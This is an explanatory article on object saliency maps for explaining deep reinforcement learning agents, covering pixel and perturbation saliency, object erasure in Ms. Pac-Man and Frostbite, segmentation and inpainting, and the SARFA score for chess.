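# Object saliency maps and object-centred inputs for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents

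## Why explain a deep reinforcement learning agent through the objects it sees?

An object saliency map is a picture that explains a single decision of a deep reinforcement learning agent by marking how much each object on the screen affected that decision. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) proposed such maps for agents that play Atari video games, along with extra inputs that mark where each kind of object is. Deep reinforcement learning agents can match or beat human players, but their decisions come from a neural network with very many weights, and a person who inspects those weights learns almost nothing about why the agent turned left.

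### How an agent learns to play Ms. Pac-Man

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through rewards instead of examples of correct behaviour. The agent repeatedly observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player steers a figure through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the few power pellets lets the figure eat the ghosts for a short while. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the joystick moves, and the reward is the change in the score.

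Chasing the next reward alone would make for poor play, since the nearest dot may lie in a dead end with a ghost behind it. The agent therefore aims at the discounted return, which adds up all future rewards and shrinks the distant ones:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 points that is 100 steps away counts for about 3.7 points now. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply choose the available action with the highest one. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of its Q-values over the actions the policy would pick.

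Q-values are hard to obtain because Ms. Pac-Man has far too many possible screens for a table with one entry each. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, a design now known as the deep Q-network, or DQN. The program turns each raw 210 × 160 pixel Atari frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84. It then stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show whether a ghost is approaching or retreating.

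The stack of 28,224 numbers goes into a convolutional network. The first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer outputs one Q-value per action. During training, the learning algorithm compares the network's estimate Q(s,a) with a target based on slightly more information, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state s′. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. The algorithm trains on moves drawn at random from a store of past play because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order.

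No one tells the network that the screen contains ghosts. Mnih and colleagues supplied no game-specific information or hand-designed visual features, and used the same architecture and settings for all seven games they tried. The network outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven and an expert human on three. Anything the network learns about ghosts, it learns as patterns of grey values that go with high or low returns.

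Atari games soon became the standard test bed, and researchers began testing on more of them. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wang, Schaul and colleagues tested a single design on 57 games. Most experiments with saliency maps for agents have also used Atari 2600 games, as Saulières reports in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The games suit this purpose, though they may be too easy. A person can name nearly everything on the screen, and the sprites mostly stand out clearly from a plain background, so objects are easy to detect.

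### Pixel saliency and perturbation saliency

A saliency map marks which parts of an input most affect a network's output, usually as a heat map laid over the image. Saulières groups the maps made for reinforcement learning agents by method, and counts seven works that use gradients, ten that alter, or perturb, the image, and fifteen that rely on attention modules inside the network. The gradient and perturbation methods matter most here because object saliency developed from them.

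Pixel saliency is the gradient method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, devised it for image classifiers, starting from a simple case. Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of each weight would then measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like one. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Q-values. Near a particular screen s₀, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

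Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s = s₀

where s is the screen written out as a list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The weights w, arranged back into the shape of the screen, form the pixel saliency map for action a. A large weight means that a tiny change to that pixel would move the Q-value a lot. Computing w takes a single backward pass through the network, so the method costs almost nothing. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of each weight, and for colour images they kept the largest across the colour channels.

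Gradient maps of agents can look persuasive. Wang and colleagues built a network with two streams, one for the state value V(s) and one for the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. They drew gradient maps of both streams on the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road and lit up when a car was directly ahead, the only time steering matters. The pattern is sensible, but it comes from two frames of one game. Gradient maps are still used. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes them for both value and policy and keeps only the pixels whose normalised gradient exceeds 0.1. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the gradient over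 20 noisy copies of the input to reduce noise in the map.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, thought gradient maps of agents were generally poor, and they had a diagnosis. The gradient describes the change to the image that would raise the output fastest, and that change need not correspond to anything that can happen in the game. Follow it and the result is usually an image that no Atari console would produce. They chose to alter the screen in a way that has a physical meaning and record what happens, which is perturbation saliency. Their alteration is a local blur. For a frame I and a pixel at position (i,j), the altered frame is

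I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and M is a Gaussian mask with a variance of 25 that is strongest at (i,j) and fades with distance. The altered frame is therefore mostly blurred near (i,j) and unchanged far away. If the ball in Pong is at (i,j), the blur smears it, and the input no longer shows exactly where it is. An older method covered the spot with a grey square, but this adds edges and a new colour that the network may react to.

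The saliency of the spot is then the size of the reaction:

S(i,j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Their agents were actor-critic networks, with one output for the policy and another for the value of the state. In the formula, u is the policy's raw scores for all the actions, before the network turns them into probabilities. A second map uses the squared change in V. Only the newest frame is blurred. To save computing time, Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which meant 256 blurred versions per map for their 80 × 80 frames. Later work, such as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), calls the technique Noise Sensitivity.

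The blur maps changed what the researchers believed about at least one agent. Their Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers had concluded that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle while it set up the shot, so the researchers reinterpreted the behaviour as a memorised sequence that worked because the opponent was fully predictable.

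### What these maps leave out

Both methods are hard to interpret on a screen as busy as Ms. Pac-Man's. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows a frame in which the agent chooses to go right, next to its pixel saliency map. The map marks a vague region of the maze, so a reader can see roughly which part of the screen mattered, but not which objects in it did or why they favoured going right. Blurring tests each spot more meaningfully, but it still tests patches rather than objects. On a frame 80 pixels wide, a mask with a standard deviation of five pixels can easily cover a ghost together with the dots and the wall beside it.

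The maps also lose the direction of the effect. A ghost in the corridor ahead should normally lower the Q-value of moving forward. Once the agent has eaten a power pellet, the same ghost is worth points and should raise that Q-value. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values and Greydanus and colleagues take squares, so either type of map could mark the ghost equally strongly in both situations, and the reader would not know whether the agent was avoiding the ghost or chasing it.

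Perturbation maps that discard the sign could keep it instead. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a general definition that keeps the sign, using the difference between the output before and after the alteration. Keeping the sign helps less with gradients. A positive gradient means that making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the Q-value, but it does not show whether the agent would be better off without the ghost.

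Region maps can still reveal real faults in an agent, and the best example comes from Ms. Pac-Man. Greydanus and colleagues made maps for agents that played the game badly. The maps lit up along corridors but gave no sign that the agents were tracking the ghosts or even the Pac-Man figure. Since eaten dots disappear, a corridor looks different once the figure has passed through, and the researchers concluded that the agents were using the corridors as a stand-in for their own position. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them, only a reward of zero. But people had to look at the coloured patches and decide which objects lay underneath. The finding was also easier to interpret because it was about something missing from the maps. When nothing near a ghost lights up, nobody has to work out whether the ghost's effect was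 positive or negative.

Object saliency erases one whole object at a time and records the change in the Q-value with its sign, or valence. Saulières reads the object map for the frame where the agent goes right as highlighting Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. That is much closer to how a person would explain the move. Iyer and colleagues first based their claim that their maps are clearer on visual inspection of this example, which is thin support, but they later ran experiments with people.

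### Explaining with objects, learning from objects

Objects can be used at two stages, which are easy to confuse because Li and colleagues introduced both in one paper.

Objects can be introduced after training, as the units of an explanation. The agent's weights stay fixed, and the agent may have received only pixels. For example, the Ms. Pac-Man map above comes from a double DQN, a variant of DQN that curbs its tendency to overestimate Q-values. That agent learned from ordinary screen images. Researchers then located the objects, erased them and measured the effect.

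Objects can also come in before training, as part of the input the agent learns from. Li and colleagues said that existing algorithms did not distinguish between kinds of object, even though enemy ships and fuel vessels in the game Riverraid affect the score differently. They added object channels to the image. This may well help the agent play better, but it doesn't make the agent easier to interpret, because the channels feed into the same sort of convolutional network as before. Saulières calls an explanation "intrinsic" if it comes from a policy that is interpretable by design, such as a set of rules, and "post-hoc" if it is produced after learning. Object saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, and object channels alone do not explain the agent.

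An agent can have object inputs, object saliency maps, or both, as in the human experiments of Iyer and colleagues, who made object maps for an agent that had also learned from object channels. Game scores can show whether object inputs help an agent play, but not whether a saliency map is right. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) explains that maps are difficult to check because nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to compare the map with. An object map is easier to read than a pixel map, but it could still be wrong.

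Learning from objects is an older idea that did not require deep networks. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, described a state as the combined attributes of all the objects in it. Their main example was Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi has a position, and the passenger has a position and a marker for being inside the taxi. All walls belong to one class, so what the agent learns at one wall applies to every other. When the researchers enlarged the grid from 500 states to 7,200, the steps of experience their learner needed rose from 529 to 821. For a comparison method that described the state by separate variables, they rose from 1,676 to 19,866.

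Diuk and colleagues also applied the approach to an Atari game, Pitfall, years before DQN. A simple routine identified objects on the screen by clusters of colour, and the learner found the shortest way across the first screen after 494 actions. The method assumed a game without chance events, and the demonstration covered only one screen. But the method learned statements such as "walking right while touching a wall has no effect", which a person can read without a saliency map.

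## How is an object saliency map computed?

Li and colleagues explain a move by asking what the agent's Q-value for that move would have been if a given object had not been on the screen. They presented the method at a conference in 2017, and Iyer and colleagues restated it a year later with the same formula. Anyone who can give the agent an image and read its Q-values can make the map, without gradients or access to the network's weights.

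The procedure starts from a trained agent and a single state s:

1. Feed s to the network and read off the Q-value of every action. Let a be the action with the highest one, which is the move to explain.
2. Find the objects in s.
3. Pick one object o and paint over it with the background colour. Call the altered state s_o.
4. Feed s_o to the network and read off the Q-value of the same action a.
5. Compute the object's saliency, w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a).
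6. Put the object back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next one.
7. Draw every object in its place, in a shade that depends on its w.

The action a stays fixed, even if the agent would choose a different one in s_o. Only the image changes, so the ghost is still in the game, and play does not continue from the altered screen. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe such edits as a way to simulate an object's absence and warn that the game could not have produced the resulting images.

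Occlusion Sensitivity, an older method that covers parts of an image with a plain square, uses the same subtraction when researchers apply it to a Q-network, as in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Li and colleagues replaced the square with the outline of an object and the arbitrary colour with the background colour. These two changes make the result readable, but they also cause most of the practical problems.

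### A worked example

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction and the agent is about to go right. A power pellet is a few steps to the right, a ghost is further along the same corridor, and a cherry is in a far corner of the maze. The Q-value of going right is 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Object erased | Q-value of going right | w |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – |
| pellet | 7 | 3 |
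| ghost | 14 | −4 |
| distant cherry | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The pellet adds 3 to the estimate, the ghost takes 4 away, and the cherry makes almost no difference. The agent goes right despite the ghost, the object with the largest effect.

The sign of w is the object's valence. Li and colleagues call an object with positive w "good" and one with negative w "bad". Because w is a change in the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong, a positive w does not establish their claim that a good object gives the agent positive future reward. The unit of w is discounted reward, on whatever scale the agent trained with. Li and colleagues scaled rewards by the largest one in the game, while the original DQN work cut every reward above 1 down to 1. An agent trained with the DQN method gets the same reward for a dot as for an edible ghost, so the w values of these objects would probably be a poor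 guide to how many points each is worth.

In *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) give the signs they expect from a sensible agent in Ms. Pac-Man. In terms of the formula above, they expect positive w for dots, pellets, cherries and edible ghosts, and negative w for ordinary ghosts, which they treat as a separate type of object from edible ghosts. They also include a saliency map for Ms. Pac-Man herself but give no expected sign for it. That seems right, because erasing the player's own figure leaves nobody to steer, and it is hard to say what "going right" would then be worth.

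These expectations depend only on the type of object, but w also depends on the action. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, a master's thesis from the same research group, made object maps for a value prediction network, an agent that plans ahead by predicting rewards and values. Pellets in the direction of the move raised the Q-value, and pellets on the other side lowered it. Sundar calls this expected, but the negative influence is rather odd as a statement about the game, since a pellet behind the player can still be collected later and can hardly make the move forward worth less. The negative sign reflects how this network estimates values.

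The three values in the table do not add up to 10, and the method does not require them to. Each w is calculated by comparing the full screen with a screen that lacks one object, so it can understate the importance of objects that have the same effect. If two ghosts block the same corridor, erasing either one leaves it blocked, so both could get a w near zero even though together they are the reason the agent stays out.

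### Which shade means what

Sundar subtracts in the opposite order, w = Q(s_o,a) − Q(s,a), so the pellet in the example gets −3, the ghost +4 and the cherry −0.1. Dark objects in Sundar's maps support the agent's action, and light ones do not.

One of these maps shows a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent goes left. The pellets up and to the left are dark, as is a row down and to the right, while the pellets at the top of the maze are light. Sundar reads the dark groups as two routes the agent might take soon: left and then up, or down and then right. That reading is plausible, but the map shows that a dark object doesn't have to lie in the direction of the move.

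The maps for Frostbite are easier to follow. In this game, a figure jumps between rows of floating ice to build an igloo, and the ice changes colour once it has been used. In one frame, the figure could jump up or down. The most attractive piece of ice is in the bottom row, and the agent jumps down. In another, the agent jumps up towards an unused piece directly above, while the used pieces below have almost no influence. In a third, the igloo is complete, none of the ice has much influence, and the agent heads for the igloo.

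A reader who applied the formula of Iyer and colleagues to these pictures, and assumed that brighter means higher, would read every one of them backwards. Iyer and colleagues say only that shading gives the relative importance of objects. But in one of their test scenes, Ms. Pac-Man went down for a group of pellets that they describe as the dark elements of the map. Dark therefore seems to mean "supports the move" there too, despite the opposite formula. Wang and colleagues also subtract in Sundar's order, but then multiply the values of everything edible by −1, so that a high number means the object has the effect they expected. Because one research group has used three conventions, the only safe way to read a map is to start by checking an object whose role is obvious.

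Scaling can also obscure the valence if it stretches the values of w so that the lowest becomes black and the highest white. In the worked example, the ghost turns black, the pellet turns white, and zero falls 57% of the way up the scale. The cherry, at 59%, is a mid-grey, which suits a value close to zero. But if the ghost is removed and the other two values stay the same, the cherry's 0.1 becomes the lowest value, and the harmless cherry turns as black as the ghost was. Using a fixed shade for zero avoids this, as does using one colour for positive values and another for negative ones.

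### How many runs of the network it takes

Li et al. and Iyer et al. both say that a map for k objects takes 2k forward passes, where a forward pass means running the network once on one input. They presumably counted two Q-values per object, one with it and one without. But Q(s,a) is the same for every object, so it only needs to be computed once. That makes k + 1 passes, or four instead of six in the example. Each pass also outputs the Q-values of all the other actions, so the same k + 1 passes yield a map for every action.

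Both papers describe the computation as manageable because k is usually not too large. Ms. Pac-Man is a partial exception, since every dot is an object and a fresh maze holds more than a hundred. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, blacking out an 84 × 84 frame one pixel at a time took 10.94 seconds per map on a single graphics card, or about 1.6 milliseconds for each of the 7,056 altered frames. At that rate, a screen with 150 objects would take roughly a quarter of a second, not counting the time to find them. The altered frames do not depend on each other, so a graphics card could also process them in a batch, which should be faster still.

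### Finding the objects

Li and colleagues find objects by template matching. They cut out a small picture of each type of object by hand, and a program slides it across the frame and marks where it closely matches. The matching template also identifies the type of object. But someone has to prepare templates for each game and for each appearance an object can have.

In the five games that Li and colleagues tried, their templates missed between 4% and 12% of objects. A missed object stays on the screen during every test and never gets a w, so on the finished map it looks the same as an object the agent ignores. This error is serious because people draw conclusions such as "the agent did not react to the ghost" from saliency maps. Wang and colleagues, who use fixed rules to turn object maps into sentences, name recogniser failures as one reason their sentences can become unreliable.

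Sundar uses a method that needs no templates, the graph-based segmentation algorithm of Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher. It divides a picture into regions of similar colour. Every pixel is a node in a graph, with edges to its eight neighbours, and the weight of an edge is the absolute difference in intensity between the two pixels. At the start each pixel is a region of its own. The algorithm then goes through the edges from the smallest difference to the largest. Where an edge joins two different regions C₁ and C₂, it merges them if

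|I(p) − I(q)| < min( Int(C₁) + K/|C₁| , Int(C₂) + K/|C₂| )

Here p and q are the pixels at the two ends of the edge, I is intensity and |C| is the number of pixels in region C. Int(C), the region's internal difference, is the largest edge weight in its minimum spanning tree (the set of edges that connects all its pixels with the smallest total weight). It is zero for a flat region. The constant K sets how much extra contrast the rule allows. The rule divides K by |C|, so small regions merge much more easily than large ones. For colour images, the algorithm applies the test to red, green and blue separately and merges two regions only if all three pass.

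For example, suppose K is 300, and a ghost and the corridor behind it each have uniform intensity. The largest difference allowed for a merge is 300/3,000 = 0.1 for a corridor of 3,000 pixels and 300/60 = 5 for a ghost of 60 pixels. If the intensity jumps by 100 at the ghost's edge, the jump exceeds the smaller of the two limits, so the regions stay separate. Two fragments of five pixels each would have a limit of 60, so slightly different shades within one small sprite can still merge.

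Sundar blurs the image slightly (a Gaussian with σ = 0.2), segments it with K = 300, and merges any region smaller than 5 pixels into a neighbour. These values suit small sprites. For comparison, Felzenszwalb's example results in *Graph Based Image Segmentation* use σ = 0.5, K of 500 or 1,000, and minimum sizes of 50 or 100 pixels. A minimum of 50 would merge every dot in Ms. Pac-Man into its surroundings. Even a minimum of 5 merges a four-pixel missile into the background, so the missile's saliency is never tested.

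A K of 300 may not be the best choice either. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* tried many settings of the same algorithm with LIME, another explanation method that erases image segments, and the highest-scoring setting had a K of 21. However, the scores measured how well the resulting maps picked out pixels that affected the agent's output, not whether the segments matched whole objects.

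Segmentation works on any game without preparation, but it uses no information about what the objects are. Two touching objects of the same colour become one region whatever the parameters, because the colour difference between them is zero, and that region gets a single w. If a ghost with a w of −4 merged with a pellet with a w of 3, erasing both might give a w of about −1, and the map would show one mildly bad object instead of two important ones. Segmentation can also split one object into several regions. A ghost with large white eyes may be split into a body and a pair of eyes, so that erasing the body leaves the eyes on the screen.

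Neither way of finding objects handles walls well, although whether a nearby ghost is a threat depends on them. Wang and colleagues list six types of object for Ms. Pac-Man (ghost, edible ghost, cherry, pellet, dot and Ms. Pac-Man), but not walls. Segmentation can return a wall as a region, but erasing it would open a passage that exists in no version of the maze, and it is unclear what the change in Q-value would mean. The map also leaves out anything else that nobody thinks of as an object. Such omissions can matter a great deal. When Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure.

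### Erasing the objects

Painting over an object with a flat background colour works well in Ms. Pac-Man, where the corridors have a single colour. It is harder in games with more than one background. In Riverraid, one of the games Li and colleagues used, the player flies along a blue river between green banks. Painting over a fuel depot in blue makes it disappear into the river, but painting it green creates an island in the player's way. A lower Q-value may then reflect the new obstacle rather than the lost fuel.

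Sundar instead fills the gap by inpainting, which reconstructs a missing part of a picture from its surroundings. The method comes from Telea's *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*. It starts at the boundary of the erased region and works inwards, filling the pixels closest to the known part of the picture first. The fast marching method keeps the pixels in this order. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the known pixels around it. Nearer pixels get more weight, as do pixels that lie along the direction in which the filling advances or on the same contour of the boundary.

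On a plain corridor the choice makes no difference, because the average of identical pixels is the same colour. Inpainting helps where the background varies, because the fill follows the local colours and nobody has to pick one colour for the whole screen. But Telea designed it for small damaged portions of an image. The web page of the Scientific Visualization and Computer Graphics group shows it removing a crack from an old photograph of Abraham Lincoln. Because the crack is thin, every missing pixel has good pixels close by. Pixels in the middle of a large sprite don't, so the fill there is likely to be a smear. Inpainting is also more sensitive to an inaccurate outline. If segmentation leaves a rim of ghost-coloured pixels outside the erased region, flat colour leaves a faint ring, but inpainting spreads the rim's colour inwards.

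No fill can recover what an object was hiding, and erasing some objects changes the situation in the game. Suppose someone erases the piece of ice under the player's feet in Frostbite. Either method will probably fill the gap with something close to the colour of the water, so the player appears to stand in the sea, where it would normally die. The Q-value drops sharply, which makes the ice look extremely valuable. The ice is valuable in a sense, but its w mixes the points for landing on it with the danger of drowning, so it cannot be compared with the w of a piece two rows away.

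The fill colour also affects results in less dramatic cases. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, maps made with black patches did well in tests that blacked out the rest of the screen and poorly in tests that replaced it with random noise. Maps made with grey patches showed the opposite pattern. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so black patches are the closest that study comes to erasing an object. Still, w always depends on the replacement used, which should be reported with the map.

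### One frame out of four

So far the state has been a single picture, but the agents of Li and colleagues receive the last four frames at once. The formula masks the object in s without specifying in how many of the four. Wang and colleagues take their object maps from the last frame only. If the masking is also limited to that frame, the ghost is still visible in the three older ones. The network then receives frames in which a ghost approaches and suddenly vanishes, rather than frames of a corridor that never had a ghost in it. If the network relies heavily on the older frames, its output might hardly change, and the ghost would get a small w even if it matters to the network's decision.

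The alternative is to erase the object from all four frames. This requires finding it four times, since a ghost moves between frames, and matching the four sightings when there are several ghosts. Dots are simpler because they don't move. Both methods are valid, but erasing the object from only the newest frame measures how much its latest sighting matters, while erasing it from all four measures how much the object matters at all. Greydanus and colleagues faced a related problem with their blur maps. Their agents receive one frame at a time and carry a memory from step to step, so blurring the newest frame doesn't change what is already in memory.

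An agent with object channels receives each object twice, once in the image and once as a patch of ones in the channel for its type, so the object has to be removed from both. Running the recogniser again on the painted-over image should remove it from the channel, provided that the recogniser does not mistake the painted area for something else.

### Agents that output probabilities

The formula needs Q-values, and many agents have none. Actor-critic agents, for example, have only V(s) and a raw score for each action, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Steps 2 and 3 carry over unchanged. Only the subtraction needs a new quantity, and there are three obvious candidates:

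- the value of the state, V(s) − V(s_o)
- the logit of the chosen action, z_a(s) − z_a(s_o)
- the probability of the chosen action, π(a|s) − π(a|s_o)

Value, action probability and logit can give conflicting results for the same object. In another example with invented numbers, an agent in a corridor can go forward or back. With no ghost present, both logits are 1, so each direction has a probability of 50%, and the state's value is 12. With a ghost behind the agent, the logit for going back falls to −1, the logit for going forward stays at 1, and the value falls to 8. The probability of going forward rises to 88%. Measured by value, the ghost's w is −4, so it is a bad object. Measured by the probability of going forward, its w is +0.38, so it supports the move. Measured by the logit for going forward, its w is 0, so it seems not to matter.

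All three numbers are correct. The value measures whether the object is good for the agent, which is closest to what valence means for Q-values, but it doesn't measure the object's effect on any particular action. The probability measures whether the object makes the move more likely, but it flattens out near 0 and 1, so an object can strengthen an already firm decision and barely change the probability. Logits do not flatten out, but only the differences between them affect behaviour. An object that raised every logit by 2 would get a w of 2 without changing the policy.

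Atrey and colleagues describe saliency as a difference in logits, and they made object maps for actor-critic agents playing Breakout and Amidar. Greydanus and colleagues also used logits for their blur maps because they gave sharper pictures than probabilities. They add up the squared changes over all actions, which avoids the problem of the unchanged logit. The ghost behind the player would therefore show up clearly in their map, but its saliency value would have no sign.

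## Does the map show why the agent chose this action over another?

Object saliency measures how much an object changes the value of one action, but an object affects the agent's choice only if it changes how the actions compare. An object with a large w can therefore leave the choice unchanged, even when one with a smaller w reverses it. This limits how well the maps explain why the agent acted as it did, which is how Iyer and colleagues present them.

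In the earlier example, Ms. Pac-Man was at a junction where going right had a Q-value of 10, with a pellet a few steps down that corridor and a ghost further along. Suppose going left has a Q-value of 8, and the ghost could chase her down either corridor, so erasing it raises both values by 4. The pellet affects only the Q-value of going right.

| Object erased | Q(right) | Q(left) | w for going right | The agent goes |
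|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 8 | – | right |
| pellet | 7 | 8 | 3 | left |
| ghost | 14 | 12 | −4 | right |

The agent goes right even without the ghost, but it turns left without the pellet. The pellet therefore explains why the agent went right. A map shaded by the size of w draws attention to the ghost instead, because the ghost has the larger effect.

A Q-value is the sum of the state's value V(s) and the action's advantage A(s,a), so w splits into the same two parts:

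w = [V(s) − V(s_o)] + [A(s,a) − A(s_o,a)]

The change in V is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action ranks highest. If the agent always takes the best action, V is the highest Q-value. Erasing the ghost raises V from 10 to 14 and leaves the advantage of going right at 0, so the ghost's whole −4 comes from V. Erasing the pellet lowers V only from 10 to 8, because the agent could still go left, and lowers the advantage of going right from 0 to −1. Two of the pellet's three points come from V and one from the advantage. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) uses the same fact to simplify what agents learn to predict, treating two predictive models as equivalent if they differ by the same amount for every action.

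The simplest repair is to subtract one object map from another. For a chosen action a and an alternative b, an object's effect on the gap between them is

c = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] − [Q(s_o,a) − Q(s_o,b)]

which is just the object's w for a minus its w for b. The pellet gets 3 − 0 = 3 and the ghost gets −4 − (−4) = 0. Erasing an object makes b overtake a exactly when c is larger than the original gap, which is 2 here. The subtraction needs no extra runs of the network.

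It also suits the way people ask for explanations. *BXRL* (2026) cites findings from cognitive science and social psychology that people want to know "why P rather than Q", even when they leave Q unsaid. But someone has to pick the alternative. That is easy at a junction with two exits, but a chess position can have dozens of legal moves, and a separate map for each would be too much to read.

### SARFA compares the action with all the others

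In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a single score that compares the chosen action with all the alternatives. Their main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so object saliency marks it as important. The white queen has the same role as the ghost in the corridor.

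Puri and colleagues want a score with two properties. Specificity means that an object should count only if it affects the chosen action more than the rest. To measure it, they turn the Q-values into proportions with a softmax and see how much the chosen action's share drops when the object disappears:

P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′), with the sum over all actions a′

Δp = P(s,a) − P(s_o,a)

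Adding the same number to every Q-value does not change P, so Δp is zero for the ghost and close to zero for the white queen.

Relevance means that an object should count for less if erasing it also rearranges the other actions. Puri and colleagues leave out the chosen action, take a new softmax over the rest, and call the result P_rem. They then measure how far P_rem shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

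D = Σ P_rem(s_o,b) ln[P_rem(s_o,b) / P_rem(s,b)], with the sum over all b other than a

K = 1 / (1 + D)

If the other actions keep their relative standing, D is 0 and K is 1. The more they shift, the closer K gets to 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller of its two inputs, so S is low whenever Δp or K is low. With an ordinary average, a high K would raise the score of an object that has no effect on the choice. The ghost, with Δp = 0 and K = 1, would score 0.5.

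With only one alternative, P_rem is always 1 and K never changes, so the example needs a third action. This action is going up, which also has a Q-value of 8, and there is a second ghost in the upper corridor. Erasing that ghost raises the Q-value of going up to 11 and leaves the other Q-values unchanged.

| Object erased | Q(right) | Q(left) | Q(up) | w | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
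| none | 10 | 8 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| pellet | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| ghost on the right | 14 | 12 | 12 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ghost above | 10 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

SARFA correctly ranks the pellet first and drops the ghost on the right. It also identifies the ghost above, which object saliency misses. That ghost has a w of 0 because it doesn't affect the value of going right, but without it the agent would go up.

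It is less clear that the ghost above should be discounted for relevance. Puri and colleagues describe a similar case in chess, where removing a black pawn on c6 makes a bishop move to b4 more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen bishop move to b6. They conclude that the pawn is irrelevant and should not be salient. That seems right for explaining why the agent chose b6, since the pawn has nothing to do with the trap, but the pawn may be the best available explanation of why it chose b6 over b4. Readers of the map need to know that the relevance term favours objects that make the chosen move good over objects that make the alternatives bad.

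The softmax causes a more practical problem, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every Q-value in the table by ten leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged but lowers the pellet's S from 0.77 to 0.13. Scores from agents trained on different reward scales are therefore not comparable. At small scales the relevance term, K, also has almost no effect unless it is tiny too, because S is roughly 2Δp when Δp is tiny.

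SARFA also omits valence. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, which cannot show that an object counts against the move. If erasing an object makes the chosen action more attractive, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean no longer makes sense. For example, the formula gives −15.6 when Δp = −0.6 and K = 0.65. The plain difference c has neither problem, but it handles only one alternative at a time.

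### The chess and Atari comparisons

Chess is unusually well suited to testing object-level explanations because the pieces are the objects and removing one leaves an ordinary empty square. Researchers therefore don't have to segment an image or choose a fill colour. Puri and colleagues remove one piece at a time, never the king, and compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The piece that makes the move is still an odd case, much like Ms. Pac-Man's own figure, because removing it also removes the move.

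The researchers collected 100 puzzles with a single correct move and asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered for it, settling disagreements by majority vote. They then scored the pieces with SARFA, object saliency and the blur method's formula, and SARFA matched the experts best. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning a piece the experts had marked outscored an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The figure stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from every position. The harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either alone and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum.

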